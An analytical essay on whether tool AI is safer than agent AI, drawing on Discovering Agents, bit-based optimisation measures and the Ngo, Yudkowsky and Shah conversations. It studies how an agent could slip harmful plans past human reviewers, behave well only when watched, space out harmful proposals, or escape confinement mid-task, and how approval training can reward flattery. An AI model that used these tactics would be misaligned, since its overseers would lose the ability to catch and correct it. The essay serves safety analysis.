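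Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances are

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{choose right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{choose left}) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

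If the experimenters change the 0.9 to 0.1 and give the mouse time to find out, the two numbers swap and the mouse starts choosing left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way has the same effect. The experimenters can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by cutting the link between position and cheese. When they do, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice.

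The phone fails this test. If drivers everywhere began turning left whenever the screen showed right, an ordinary route planner would go on displaying the same directions, so it isn't an agent with respect to where the cars go. The driver would adapt once told that her phone had left and right mixed up, so she and the phone pass the test as a pair, but only because she passes it herself.

When drivers complain about a route planner, the company that makes it will rewrite it, so the planner and the company together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. A thermostat won't change if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A user and a tool may therefore belong to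 a larger system that includes a developer whose goals have shaped the tool's advice.

### A tool that only predicts and a person who only follows

The most telling case in *Discovering Agents* for the argument about tools is a standard design for learning systems called actor-critic. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring. The actor then takes an action on the critic's advice. If $Y$ is the critic's estimate for the action taken and $R$ is the reward that follows, the two parts have these objectives:

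$$\text{critic: } -(R - Y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{actor: } Y$$

The critic aims only to be accurate, and the actor aims only to do what the critic rates highest. A detailed description of the system therefore has two agents with different objectives. A coarser description that leaves out the advice passing between them has only one agent, which tries to change the world to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as correct.

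They reject a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mere mechanism. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that nothing is trying to influence the world, although the system plainly is. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt such analyses.

Karnofsky's tool resembles the critic, since it predicts what would follow from each option and reports which scores best. A user who always takes the top option resembles the actor. Even if the tool's designers prove that it aims only at accurate prediction, they haven't shown what the tool and user will do together. This analogy gives the comparison of S1 and S2 some formal support, but only for users who always follow the tool's recommendation. A user who also cares about other things, such as the tenants' heating, isn't maximising $Y$.

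The test has trouble with partners who share a goal. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to learn, and both want the same outcome. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which the paper describes as a mistake and expresses hope of correcting. The result can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, its effects may be labelled as decisions instead. The forum post *grokking the intentional stance*, in the tradition of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, goes further and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. If that is right, we shouldn't expect calling the pair one system or two to settle anything about safety. We would have to ask which description predicts what the pair will do in new situations.

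*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns prediction into a score. The idea is to see how much better we can predict someone's choices by supposing that they pursue a given goal, with any degree of competence, than by guessing at random. Suppose there are four routes to the hospital and the goal $U$ is worth 1 for travelling on the fastest route and 0 for any other. The purposeful choosers are those who pick route $a$ with probability

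$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)}$$

When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and as it rises they choose the fastest route more and more reliably. The score for someone's actual habits, $\pi$, comes from the value of $\beta$ that fits them best:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{4}\right]$$

With some invented habits, the scores come out as follows.

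| | How often it chooses or displays the fastest route | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 50% | 0.21 |
| Driver with the planner, usually following it | 90% | 1.37 |
| Planner, with a driver who always follows it | 100% | 2 |
| Planner, on a table where nobody looks at it | 100% | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same software with the same display. When nobody follows the planner, its display doesn't affect anyone's journey, so the goal of a fast journey doesn't help predict which route it will display. When somebody follows it, the planner gets the maximum score for that goal. On the table, it would score 2 for the goal of displaying the fastest route whether or not anyone followed it. How strongly a tool is directed at outcomes in the world may therefore depend on its users as well as its code.

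A high score doesn't mean success, either. The full definition compares a person with choosers at every attainable level of performance, including very bad ones. Someone who always avoided the fastest route would score 0.42, because knowing the goal would help us predict those choices too.

### Counting selection in bits

It is tempting to settle which part does the selecting by measuring how much each part narrows the options. The usual measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. We count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the logarithm:

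$$\text{bits} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result counts as $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits of optimisation.

Suppose that a tool searches $2^{60}$ plans and shows its user the best 8, and that she picks the one she likes most. Together they have narrowed $2^{60}$ plans down to one, which takes 60 bits. They divide the work like this:

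$$\underbrace{\log_2\frac{2^{60}}{8}}_{\text{tool: } 57} + \underbrace{\log_2\frac{8}{1}}_{\text{person: } 3} = 60$$

The tool does 95% of the selecting, which shows how little of the search the person could have done herself. If she read one plan a second, going through all $2^{60}$ would take her about 37 billion years. But we would need to know much more than the 95% figure before concluding that she hardly matters or isn't in charge.

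The measure counts how much searching the tool does, but one thing it leaves out is who chose what to search for. If she had asked for a cure for malaria instead of a cheaper battery, the tool would have shown her a different set of eight plans. If there were 1,024 things she might have asked for, choosing one would take only 10 bits, but that choice would determine what the tool used its 57 bits to search for.

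The division also depends on the order of the steps, even if the final plan is the same. If she first rules out every plan that takes more than a year, and this leaves $2^{50}$ plans, she has done 10 bits before the tool starts. The tool then does 47, and she does the last 3.

Adding a "none of these" button would give her nine options instead of eight. Since $\log_2 9$ is about 3.17, her share would grow by only 0.17 bits. But if all eight plans would kill her, that button is worth more than the other 60 bits together. The measure uses only the order in which someone ranks the outcomes, so a slight improvement and a rescue from disaster can count the same. Her choice among the eight plans would also still count as 3 bits if they differed only in their fonts, even though it would achieve nothing.

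The figure of 60 bits also assumes that the right comparison is a random draw from the full list. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows a different baseline, a default distribution for what would happen if nobody acted or if they took some default action. Suppose that without the tool she would have had one chance in 1,024 of thinking of an equally good plan. Measured against that baseline, the pair's result is worth 10 bits. Both figures are valid, but the second is usually more useful because it measures what the tool adds to what people can already do.

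Finally, the amount of selection depends on whose ranking of the plans is used. The tool's share is 57 bits by its own scoring rule. If that rule is unrelated to what she wants, the eight plans are a random sample with respect to her preferences. The best of eight random plans is typically around the top ninth, which is worth about 3 bits. So the same episode can count as at least 57 bits of selection by the tool's scoring rule and about 3 by her ranking.

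### Whose goal the pair pursues

When a tool's goal matches its user's, their behaviour doesn't show whose goal they are pursuing. We can find out by looking at cases where the goals differ. Suppose a petrol company pays the makers of a route planner to send drivers past its stations. A driver using the planner wants to reach the hospital as fast as possible and doesn't know that a quicker road exists. She and the planner will pass one of the company's stations every time, from any starting point, even after she takes a wrong turn. Together they are an effective outcome pump, but the outcome they produce partly serves the company's goal instead of hers.

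This is harder when the parts do their jobs badly. *preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, a forum post about programs built from layers of smaller programs, raises the question of how we can say that the whole has a goal when each part may be inefficient at its own job. A route planner might send its driver past a petrol station because the station secretly sponsors it, or because its map is out of date. The kind of experiment that *Discovering Agents* describes would help distinguish the two. If the company rerouted its drivers after the station closed, that would point to sponsorship, whereas a detour that lasted until someone corrected the map would probably be an error.

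A tool can also change what its user wants. Kenton and colleagues examine a system that recommends content and is rewarded for clicks. People with more extreme views may be easier to predict, so the system can get more reward by making its users more extreme. In earlier work, Everitt (one of those colleagues) and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for real clicks. They argued that this would remove the incentive to shift users' opinions.

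*Discovering Agents* finds a gap in this. If the designers fitted the model to records of what people clicked after seeing earlier recommendations, the data already includes the effect of recommendations on opinions. If people had reacted differently, the model and its recommendations would have been different too. The system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though it only displays recommendations and leaves every click to the user. We can't safely say that the person and tool together pursue the user's goal if the tool influenced that goal.

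At the opposite extreme, which Christiano calls implicit consequentialism, a machine always takes the action its user would have asked for. If the user selects actions by their consequences, the machine does too. But building it adds no new goal to the world, because all of the goal-directed reasoning comes from the user and the machine only amplifies it. There is also no risk of misspecifying the machine's goals, because nobody specifies any.

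This is the best reply to the charge that a person and a tool are just another dangerous agent. On this view, the pair steers the world, and the machine may even do much of the work, but the pair has no goal that the person lacks. S1 and S2 differ in where G comes from. The user in S1 already has G, while a programmer has to write G down or train it into S2, and may get it wrong.

Christiano presents this as the best case, and raises two difficulties himself. First, the machine may be optimising for something internally, and training or design has also optimised the machine. Second, users reason imperfectly and will want help that goes beyond what they could have thought of. He hopes to make all the optimisation in the system reflect the user's preferences, and to have people and AI systems work in teams with more foresight than any single system they oversee. He doesn't think this will be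 easy, but he is optimistic.

The example in bits shows why wanting more help from the tool is a serious problem. The user couldn't have told the tool to produce those eight plans, since she would never have found them. Her goal affects which plans the tool picks only through a scoring rule, which stands in for what she would say if she could examine all $2^{60}$. With a route planner, the rule closely matches her wishes, because travel time covers nearly everything she cares about in a route. When she asks for something like a cure for malaria, the rule has to cover far more, and Christiano's claim that nobody specifies a goal stops being true. So the more selecting the tool does beyond what its user could direct, the less she can rely on having supplied the goal.

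A reader of Christiano's account had wanted to use "implicitly consequentialist" for a different idea. In this other sense, the term describes natural selection, which has no model of the future yet favours whatever leads to more offspring, whereas humans form goals explicitly. A tool could also fit this description, since retraining it on its users' approval can select for flattery even if neither the developers nor the program represents flattery as a goal. Both ideas can apply to the same tool, because its behaviour can reflect the user's goals through her requests and other pressures through the tool's history.

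### When the user's own goal is harmful

The appeal of implicit consequentialism depends entirely on the user. If he wants to rule the world by force, a machine that faithfully helps him achieve that goal is worse than one that gets the goal wrong. Karnofsky had conceded this to Tallinn.

The commenters in 2012 argued about a crazy dictator whose tool tells him the best strategy for taking over the world. One thought he would remain vulnerable, because someone could still assassinate him and his plan, however clever, couldn't unfold faster than his victims could notice and react. Another replied that a very capable tool would also give him unusually good plans for avoiding assassination, partly because he would need fewer human advisers and managers, whose loyalty is imperfect. Its medical advice might lengthen his life, too. A person's slowness and mortality are real limits, but a tool can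 help with both.

That commenter still saw one advantage of a tool over an agent. Somebody might take the tool away from the dictator and put it to another use, and the dictator might not think to use the tool to prevent this. An agent capable of taking over the world would presumably think of it. Apart from that, the commenter held that the tool is no safer than the dictator, and that running an AI as a tool is safer than running it as an agent only if the agent would be less trustworthy than the dictator.

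The dispute was partly about what "tool" meant. The commenter had in mind a tool that takes over the world when the dictator tells it to, as a can opener opens a can rather than explaining how to open one. Karnofsky's tool gives instructions, so the dictator would still need soldiers, engineers and clerks to carry out the plan, and some of them might refuse.

A more recent argument about misuse is a reply to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He holds that AI systems threaten humanity's future when they combine advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what it would mean to gain power over people. According to the reply, a catastrophe doesn't require all three to be in the machine. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the reply's version, the AI is still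 skilled at production but doesn't do the strategic planning. Instead, a person who wants power writes the step-by-step plans, makes the decisions that call for judgement, hides the operation and expands it. If almost everyone else dies or permanently loses control over their future, it makes little difference to them that a person devised the strategy.

An obvious objection is that this only moves the planning from one part of the system to another, so that the person and the machine together have everything Carlsmith listed. The reply grants that they do, but holds that it matters where the planning happens, for practical reasons:

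- **Prevention.** Laws, access controls and police work can stop a person from misusing a machine. Preventing a machine from developing dangerous aims of its own is an unsolved technical problem.
- **Detection.** A person who directs a machine has to send it instructions and move money and equipment around. Other people can see some of this, whereas an AI's own reasoning may be opaque.
- **Scale.** One person can direct only so many machines at once.

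It also predicts that the danger will arrive sooner, because a very capable system may be easier to build than one that is also a good strategist.

These differences are real, but in the scenario a human makes the plan and a machine carries it out, whereas with tool AI the machine makes the plan and a human carries it out. Stuxnet, the reply's own historical example, was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran. It had no aims or strategy, and its makers needed years of planning, detailed intelligence and careful coordination to use it. A tool that could produce such plans on request would do much of the difficult work. Fewer people would also have to know about the attack, which would reduce the chance that one of them informs the police.

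Giving everyone the tool, so that its users restrain one another, works better against some dangers than others. If one shopkeeper uses it to cheat his customers, they can use their own copies to check the bill. If one person in a million uses it to design a contagious disease, the other 999,999 may not be able to make and distribute a vaccine in time, even with equally good advice. Restricting access leaves the tool with a few people whom the rest can't match. Restrictions may also be hard to maintain, because anyone who obtains a copy of the software can make more for almost nothing, which isn't true of nuclear weapons.

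## Using a tool compared with vetting an agent's plans

A user with good intentions can still carry out a harmful plan by mistake. Suppose a town's engineer uses an AI to plan how to stop the river flooding. The AI might be a tool that prints a plan and stops, or an agent that could operate the floodgates itself but has orders to submit each plan and wait for her approval. In both cases, the AI searches for a plan, she vets it (examines it before deciding whether anyone should carry it out), and the plan should go ahead only if she approves it.

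The two arrangements may seem about equally safe, and people could draw opposite lessons from that. Someone who trusts tools could stop worrying about agents as long as somebody reads their plans first, while someone who thinks a clever agent would get a harmful plan past the engineer would have to stop trusting tools.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim is a reconstruction. Several people came close to it in the conversations MIRI hosted in 2021, but none stated it outright. In his notes on the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares compared an AI that revises its plans by itself with a loop in which an AI and a person revise them together. He regarded both as plans in the relevant sense and thought that, if they worked, both would probably steer outcomes in the way that worried Yudkowsky.

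When Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, talked with Yudkowsky that November, he had understood Yudkowsky to mean that any plan capable of building nanomachines is dangerous, whoever wrote it. Shah thought this was obviously false if the planner had good motives. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, made far more intelligent, would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. Soares answered that he could help the aliens but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky said that he could do it for a large enough bribe.

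Shah then restated the point as one about reading. On this version, people gain no safety from reading a superintelligence's plan, because it would simply have chosen a plan that convinced them and killed everyone anyway. Together with Yudkowsky's typist, who gains no safety by retyping DNA sequences from a screen, this suggests the following argument:

1. A plan's effects depend on what it contains and how people carry it out, and not on whether we call its author a tool or an agent.
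2. In both arrangements, the plan takes effect only if the reviewer approves it.
3. One arrangement can therefore be safer only if its AI proposes better plans, its reviewer catches more of the bad ones, or its AI does less harm in other ways.
4. Calling the AI a tool guarantees none of these.

The argument works against anyone who relies on the word "tool", but not against someone who has a particular design in mind, since that design might well lead to better plans or easier review. Soares accepted something like this when Shah suggested that the danger seems to require a badly motivated planner. He replied that aiming a powerful optimiser is the hard part, and that he would consider the problem mostly solved if he had one that only produced plans for reaching a given goal while leaving people able to correct them.

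### What would make the two equal

For the engineer to be exactly as safe with the tool as with the agent, four things must hold:

1. The tool and the agent propose the same plans, equally often.
2. The same person reviews them, with the same care.
3. She has the same information about each plan.
4. Neither AI affects the world except through the plans it submits.

The condition about care might not hold, because people could vet an agent's plans more carefully than a tool's. An engineer who believes her tool is harmless may skim its plans, while one who thinks she is protecting the town from an agent may read every page. The tool could then be more dangerous than the agent, even if its plans were slightly better.

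Giving the engineer the same information from an agent as from a tool is harder than it looks. Karnofsky's tool would report the next-best plans and the intermediate consequences of the plan it ranked first. The engineer could demand the same report from an agent, but the agent might choose what to include in order to influence her.

More information isn't always safer, either. In a logged exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that a planner might give only a short, high-level description, which would leave less room for manipulating whoever carried it out. They disagreed about how much this would help. Yudkowsky said he could easily write a program that safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, by printing a message asking Ngo to go and do it. He thought the danger came from how hard the AI had to work to find the plan, and he asked why people hadn't already thought of the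 plan if a short one was enough.

Some short instructions are hard to discover but easy to use. For example, "Wash your hands between patients" fits on a card, but for most of history doctors didn't do it. "Build a reservoir upstream" is also short and gives a scheming agent little room to hide anything, but an engineer still has to design the dam.

### How many harmful plans get through

We can write down how the plans and the review combine. Let $q$ be the share of proposed plans that are harmful, $m$ the chance that the reviewer misses the harm in such a plan and approves it, and $a$ the chance that she approves a good one. Harmful plans that she approves make up $qm$ of all proposals, and good plans that she approves make up $(1-q)a$. The harmful share of the plans she accepts is therefore

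$$h = \frac{qm}{qm + (1-q)a}$$

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the engineer's tool proposes a harmful plan 1% of the time. She misses the harm in 10% of those plans, and she approves 90% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are harmful and she approves 10 of them, along with 8,910 of the 9,900 good ones. About 0.11% of the plans she approves are therefore harmful.

An agent proposes a harmful plan 20% of the time and disguises these plans well enough that she misses half of them. Out of 10,000 plans, she approves 1,000 harmful ones and 7,200 good ones. About 12% of the plans she approves are therefore harmful, which is more than a hundred times the tool's figure.

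| | She misses 10% of harmful plans | She misses 50% of harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of proposals are harmful | 0.11% of accepted plans are harmful | 0.56% |
| 20% of proposals are harmful | 2.7% | 12% |

The tool does better here only because the example gives it better plans and an easier review. A badly trained tool could belong in the bottom row of the table, and a well-trained agent could belong in the top row.

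If the engineer approves harmful plans as often as good ones, so that $m = a$, then $h = q$ and her review leaves the harmful share unchanged. Her review can even raise it. Suppose that she becomes so cautious that she approves only 10% of good plans, but the harmful 1% are so persuasive that she approves them all. The harmful share of what she accepts rises to about 9%, because she rejects most of the good plans and none of the harmful ones.

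The formula gives the risk per accepted plan, but people may accept many more plans from an AI they trust. If the approvals are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ accepted plans is harmful is $1-(1-h)^n$. This is 73% for ten plans from the agent and 67% for a thousand plans from the tool. A town that used its tool a hundred times as much as it would have used an agent would lose most of the safety advantage if all harmful plans were equally bad. In practice their severity varies, but this calculation counts a plan that wastes the flood budget the same as one that floods the town.

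### Plans chosen to pass review

A reviewer's chance of missing a harmful plan depends on how the plan was chosen. An auditor who catches nine in ten honest mistakes in a company's accounts may catch a much smaller share of frauds, because a fraudster can find out what auditors check.

A comment on the published exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky describes two kinds of accident that could happen when someone asks an AI for a "nanobot plan". In one, the AI hands over a booby trap that looks like a nanobot plan. The commenter saw two possible defences. People could make sure the AI is actually trying to write a nanobot plan, which would mean solving the whole alignment problem. Or they might manage to thoroughly understand a plan they were too stupid to invent, which the commenter called "awfully fraught".

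An agent could set such a trap without any ill will towards the reviewer. Suppose the town's agent aims to keep the river low. Diverting the water through the next village would achieve this, but only if the engineer approves, so the agent has a reason to submit a plan whose maps stop at the town boundary. If it considers a thousand harmful plans and she would miss the harm in 100 of them, an agent that can predict her reactions will submit one of those 100. She would then miss the harm in every plan she actually sees, even though her miss rate over the whole thousand is 10%.

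A tool that scores plans as Karnofsky's sketch does would leave the flooded village on the map. Its plans may be harmful as often as the agent's, but the engineer catches many more of the harmful ones. In the table, this is the difference between 2.7% and 12%. This is probably the best argument that tools are safer than vetted agents, but it depends on the tool actually working this way.

Another commenter thought the more central difficulty was posing the problem in a way that captures what people want. The commenter who wrote about nanobots agreed that this was another way to fail, but not that it was more central. This difficulty affects tools and agents about equally. If the engineer forgets to mention the town's wells, either AI may return a plan that poisons them, and she will probably overlook the wells again when she reads the plan.

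A reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation asked why people couldn't request plans that would succeed if people carried them out. A commenter replied that any definition of "succeed" would have the same kind of gaps. The commenter accepted that an AI could safely grant narrow wishes whose details people fully understand, but doubted that such wishes could prevent a catastrophe, because a project large enough to do that would be irreversible and bound up with everything people value.

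### Harm before the plan arrives

In the other kind of accident, there may be no plan to review. After the AI starts running, its owners think it is working on the nanobot plan while it is actually breaking out of its confinement and taking over the world.

The nanobot comment gives a reason why a system that only has to write something down might take dangerous actions. The commenter argued that if a plan requires new insights, the only way to produce it is to build something agent-like that is trying to produce it. That system has to choose what to do next, such as rereading an article or thinking through a possibility, and set itself smaller goals, such as learning more about the chemistry of boron. It probably also has to monitor its own thinking. All of this is harmless as long as it stays inside the machine. But taking over more computers would also help the system understand boron,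 and the commenter knew of no way to build a powerful AI agent that would definitely never take steps like that.

Review gives no protection here. Let $e$ be the chance that the AI does serious harm while it is working. If that doesn't happen, it submits one plan, and the chance that the request ends in harm is

$$e + (1-e)\,qm$$

With the tool's earlier figures, $qm$ is 0.1%. If $e$ is 1%, the total is about 1.1%, and a reviewer who never missed anything would reduce it only to 1%.

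Karnofsky's program would avoid most of this danger because it works through the possible actions in a fixed way and doesn't decide what to study. But if the commenter's argument is right, such a program couldn't produce a nanobot plan. A tool that could produce one would have to direct its own research, as the agent does.

I would expect the word "only" to be the weak point in that argument, if a report could expect anything; 

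the evidence for it is an analogy with how people do research. Isolating the computer would also block some harmful steps, although it would do nothing about a booby trap in the plan.

### Steering over many rounds

A real engineer would probably consult her AI every week, and a series of acceptable plans can add up to an unacceptable result. For example, a purchasing adviser might recommend a new supplier in March and a longer contract in June, and after five years her brother's firm could be supplying everything, even though her employer read each recommendation and each was reasonable when he approved it.

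An agent with a lasting goal can work the same way, and it can learn from rejections. If the engineer has a 10% chance of missing the harm in each plan, and her mistakes are independent, an agent that keeps submitting harmful plans has a 52% chance of getting one approved within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. A sensible engineer would become suspicious long before then, so the agent would do better to space out the harmful plans among good ones.

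Yudkowsky described to Shah how a system might begin to include people in its planning without anyone intending it. In this scenario, developers train a system on video games, text, puzzles and simple tasks with robots. The system eventually learns that some of its difficulties involve the people who produce the text, and it starts making plans to influence them. Yudkowsky compared this with learning to deal with Goombas, the small enemies that walk towards the player in *Super Mario Brothers*.

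The same conversation includes a reason to be wary of a good record. Soares listed three explanations for a young, weak AI's willingness to accept correction:

- It is built to accept correction.
- It is pursuing what is good, and would stop accepting correction if it thought that its overseers were wrong.
- It is pursuing something else, and has calculated that accepting this correction is better for its goals than risking shutdown.

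All three would look the same to the engineer. Yudkowsky likewise imagined a system that makes accurate predictions when it expects people to check them, and very different ones when it suspects that nobody will.

This affects Karnofsky's suggestion that people could drop parts of the review as those parts proved reliable. If a tool makes mistakes at a steady rate, a thousand good plans are strong evidence that the next one will be good. But if an agent behaves well because of the review, its good plans are evidence only of how it behaves under review, and relaxing the review removes its reason to behave well. A tool that starts afresh with each request has fewer opportunities to pursue a long-term strategy, unless its user supplies the history, for example by pasting in last month's plan.

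### Whether approval gives a tool the same faults

Retraining a tool on approval makes it favour plans that win approval, but whether this makes it more dangerous depends on which plans the reviewers approve. Suppose that each round of retraining makes every kind of plan more common in proportion to its approval rate. If $q_0$ is the harmful share at the start and $q_n$ the share after $n$ rounds, then

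$$\frac{q_n}{1-q_n} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{m}{a}\right)^n$$

When reviewers approve 10% of harmful plans and 90% of good ones, each round of training cuts the odds of a harmful plan ninefold, so the tool becomes safer. But suppose one kind of flood plan looks cheap for five years and causes a disaster in the tenth, and reviewers look only five years ahead. They approve 99% of these plans, so the odds of getting one grow by a tenth each round. If these plans are 1% of the tool's output at the start, they are about 10% after 25 rounds, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100.

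A low average miss rate is therefore not enough. The reviewers might catch nearly every other kind of harmful plan, but the training would still fill the tool's output with the one kind they prefer to good plans, even if nobody intended it.

Yudkowsky made a more general argument in February 2022, in a follow-up to his conversation with Shah. When people rate events as good or bad, their ratings depend on how their error-prone brains interpret those events. A system that accurately learns what produces the ratings will learn the errors too. If it then tries a manipulation and the rating goes up, it can correctly conclude that the manipulation serves the objective people gave it.

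Shah had been more hopeful that a system would learn roughly the right thing. It would already understand human concepts from its earlier training on text, and he didn't find it shocking that further training might connect those concepts in the right way. He also wondered why people couldn't use other AI systems to help them judge, so that the supervisor would be smarter than the system it supervised. That would reduce the errors in the ratings, which Yudkowsky saw as the source of the problem, but only if people could rely on the helpers.

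Commenters on the first exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky had a similar dispute. One argued that if people reward a system for competent answers while they can still understand them, it will keep giving competent answers after they no longer can, and saw no reason why rewarding answers that fit human values wouldn't work equally well. Another replied that almost any sufficiently complex, long-term reward encourages competence, but very few reliably encourage good values. The first commenter largely agreed, and now thought that messy rewards might produce an approximation that works while the system is weak compared with its teachers but does something strange once it is strong.

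Training a tool for approval doesn't necessarily give it the agent's other faults. If developers score each plan separately, as soon as the engineer has read it, they don't reward a plan for making her easier to persuade next month. But if they score the tool by how satisfied she is after a year, they may well reward it for making her dependent on its advice.

### Whether withholding execution helps enough

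In the summary that opens his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah argued that reading plans before acting on them raises the level of intelligence at which the problem leads to extinction, though he didn't claim that it would solve the problem. A written plan can kill everyone only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. If an AI carries out its own plans, they don't need to be that complicated.

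He compared this level with the level needed for a pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for a feat large enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he says he doesn't plan to carry out, is building nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. Shah thought there was a real chance that withholding execution, along with similar measures, would prevent extinction up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires.

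Yudkowsky replied that it was "not a significant improvement" if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world in human hands. He added that if the plans were too weak to have inhumanly large consequences, the AI would be about as useful as a rock. Soares later said that keeping the AI from executing its plans helps, but very little.

We can separate what they agree on from what they don't by imagining three levels of capability:

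- $C_{\text{alone}}$, at which an AI that carries out its own plans would cause a catastrophe
- $C_{\text{vetted}}$, at which its plans would cause one even if people read them first
- $C_{\text{useful}}$, at which its plans would be good enough for a pivotal act

Withholding execution makes the decisive difference if

$$C_{\text{alone}} < C_{\text{useful}} < C_{\text{vetted}}$$

Shah could be right that vetting raises the capability at which an AI becomes catastrophic, and Yudkowsky could also be right that it doesn't raise it enough. On an invented scale, an AI acting alone might become catastrophic at a capability of 40, and a vetted one at 60. If a pivotal act takes a capability of 50, vetting could save the world. If it takes 80, attempting one would still be catastrophic, even though vetting raised the limit by half.

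Yudkowsky suspected that optimists were picturing two different AIs. They imagine the AI supplying complete recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He thought one concrete example would expose the problem. A design for nanomachines might involve megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place, and no human could check what all of them were for.

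Shah didn't accept that this described him. He said an AI assistant could label the parts of a neural network in terms that people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. In their log, Shah and Yudkowsky agree that these uses differ from having an AI hand over a complete solution. Yudkowsky said that this kind of help had always been part of the plan, but that he didn't expect it to be enough. He thought it might give people better evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop. Shah answered that developers could train a system on the inputs that made it misbehave, which would at least be an attempt to change it.

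His examples don't fit neatly on the scale, because none of them is a plan for a pivotal act. They would help only by making later systems safer, and Shah thought alignment was easy enough for this to matter a lot. A commenter on the earlier exchange also argued that there must be some range of capability in which AI could do superhuman alignment research but not pivotal acts, but conceded that AI might pass through it very quickly. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he expected AI to go from roughly human ability to being able to destroy the world in less than about five years.

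They also disagreed about what to assume when nobody knows where the limits are. Shah often agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving some problem Yudkowsky had raised, but he didn't see why failing to solve it meant near-certain death. He said an uncharitable reader might accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of a "Murphy bias", the assumption that whatever isn't proven safe will go as badly as possible.

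Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to rockets. A new rocket can explode without anything unusual going wrong, because the forces in it are large compared with the strength of its materials. The first few launches usually fail even when the engineers try hard. He thought powerful AI would be similar, except that nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

The analogy supports caution about plans that people can't test. It gives less reason to think that vetting fails at any particular level of capability, because that depends on whether the reader can check the plan. The engineer can check the calculations if the town's AI proposes a higher flood wall, but if it proposes a page of DNA letters for a plant that will hold the riverbank together, her approval may mean only that nothing on the page alarmed her.

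## How well people can check plans they could not have made

People can often check things they couldn't have produced. Someone who can't cook, for example, can still tell that soup is too salty. The town's engineer may likewise be able to check a flood plan from her AI that she could never have written. Using a tool and vetting an agent's plans both depend on how often she can do this.

A harmful plan can get past a careful reader because its effects are hidden, because nobody thought to ask about them, or because the plan is too long to read. Suppose a woman buys a house with a damp cellar, a noisy neighbour and a crack in the foundations. She missed the damp because the seller had painted over it, the neighbour because she never thought to ask who lived next door, and the crack because it was on page 640 of the surveyor's report. The remedies differ. If she had trusted the seller less,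 she might have scraped at the paint, but she still wouldn't have found out about the neighbour.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. Checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product with an ordinary computer.

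A machine-checked proof has the same advantage. The author writes it in a formal language, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a short list of rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. The result doesn't depend on how the author found the proof or on the author's motives. Mathematicians can therefore accept a machine-checked proof from an AI, even of a theorem that none of them could prove.

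Even when a proof checker verifies an AI's proof, people still have to read the theorem and its assumptions. Suppose an AI proves that a bridge design will hold 40 tonnes. The checker confirms that this follows from the assumptions, but not that the steel is as strong as assumed. If the assumptions leave out wind, the bridge could blow down even though the proof is valid.

A proof is easy to check because everything that makes it correct is on the page. A plan is harder to check because its quality depends mostly on facts that aren't on the page. To check a plan for a dam meant to last fifty years, the reader has to predict whether it will last that long, which takes much the same knowledge of concrete, silt and weather as designing it. Waiting to see whether the dam lasts could reveal a flaw too late to protect the people living downstream. Most work falls between a proof and a dam in how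 hard it is to check.

| What the AI produces | How people could check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of a number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| A formal proof | Run the checker and read the theorem | False assumptions about the world |
| A computer program | Run it on test cases | Cases that nobody tested |
| A drug | Give it to volunteers in a trial | Rare or late side effects |
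| A fifty-year flood plan | Compare it with past floods and with models of the river | Most of what happens in the fifty years |

Confirming a flaw is also usually easier than finding it. The house buyer would have recognised the crack at once if someone had pointed her to page 640.

### Effects that nobody thinks to ask about

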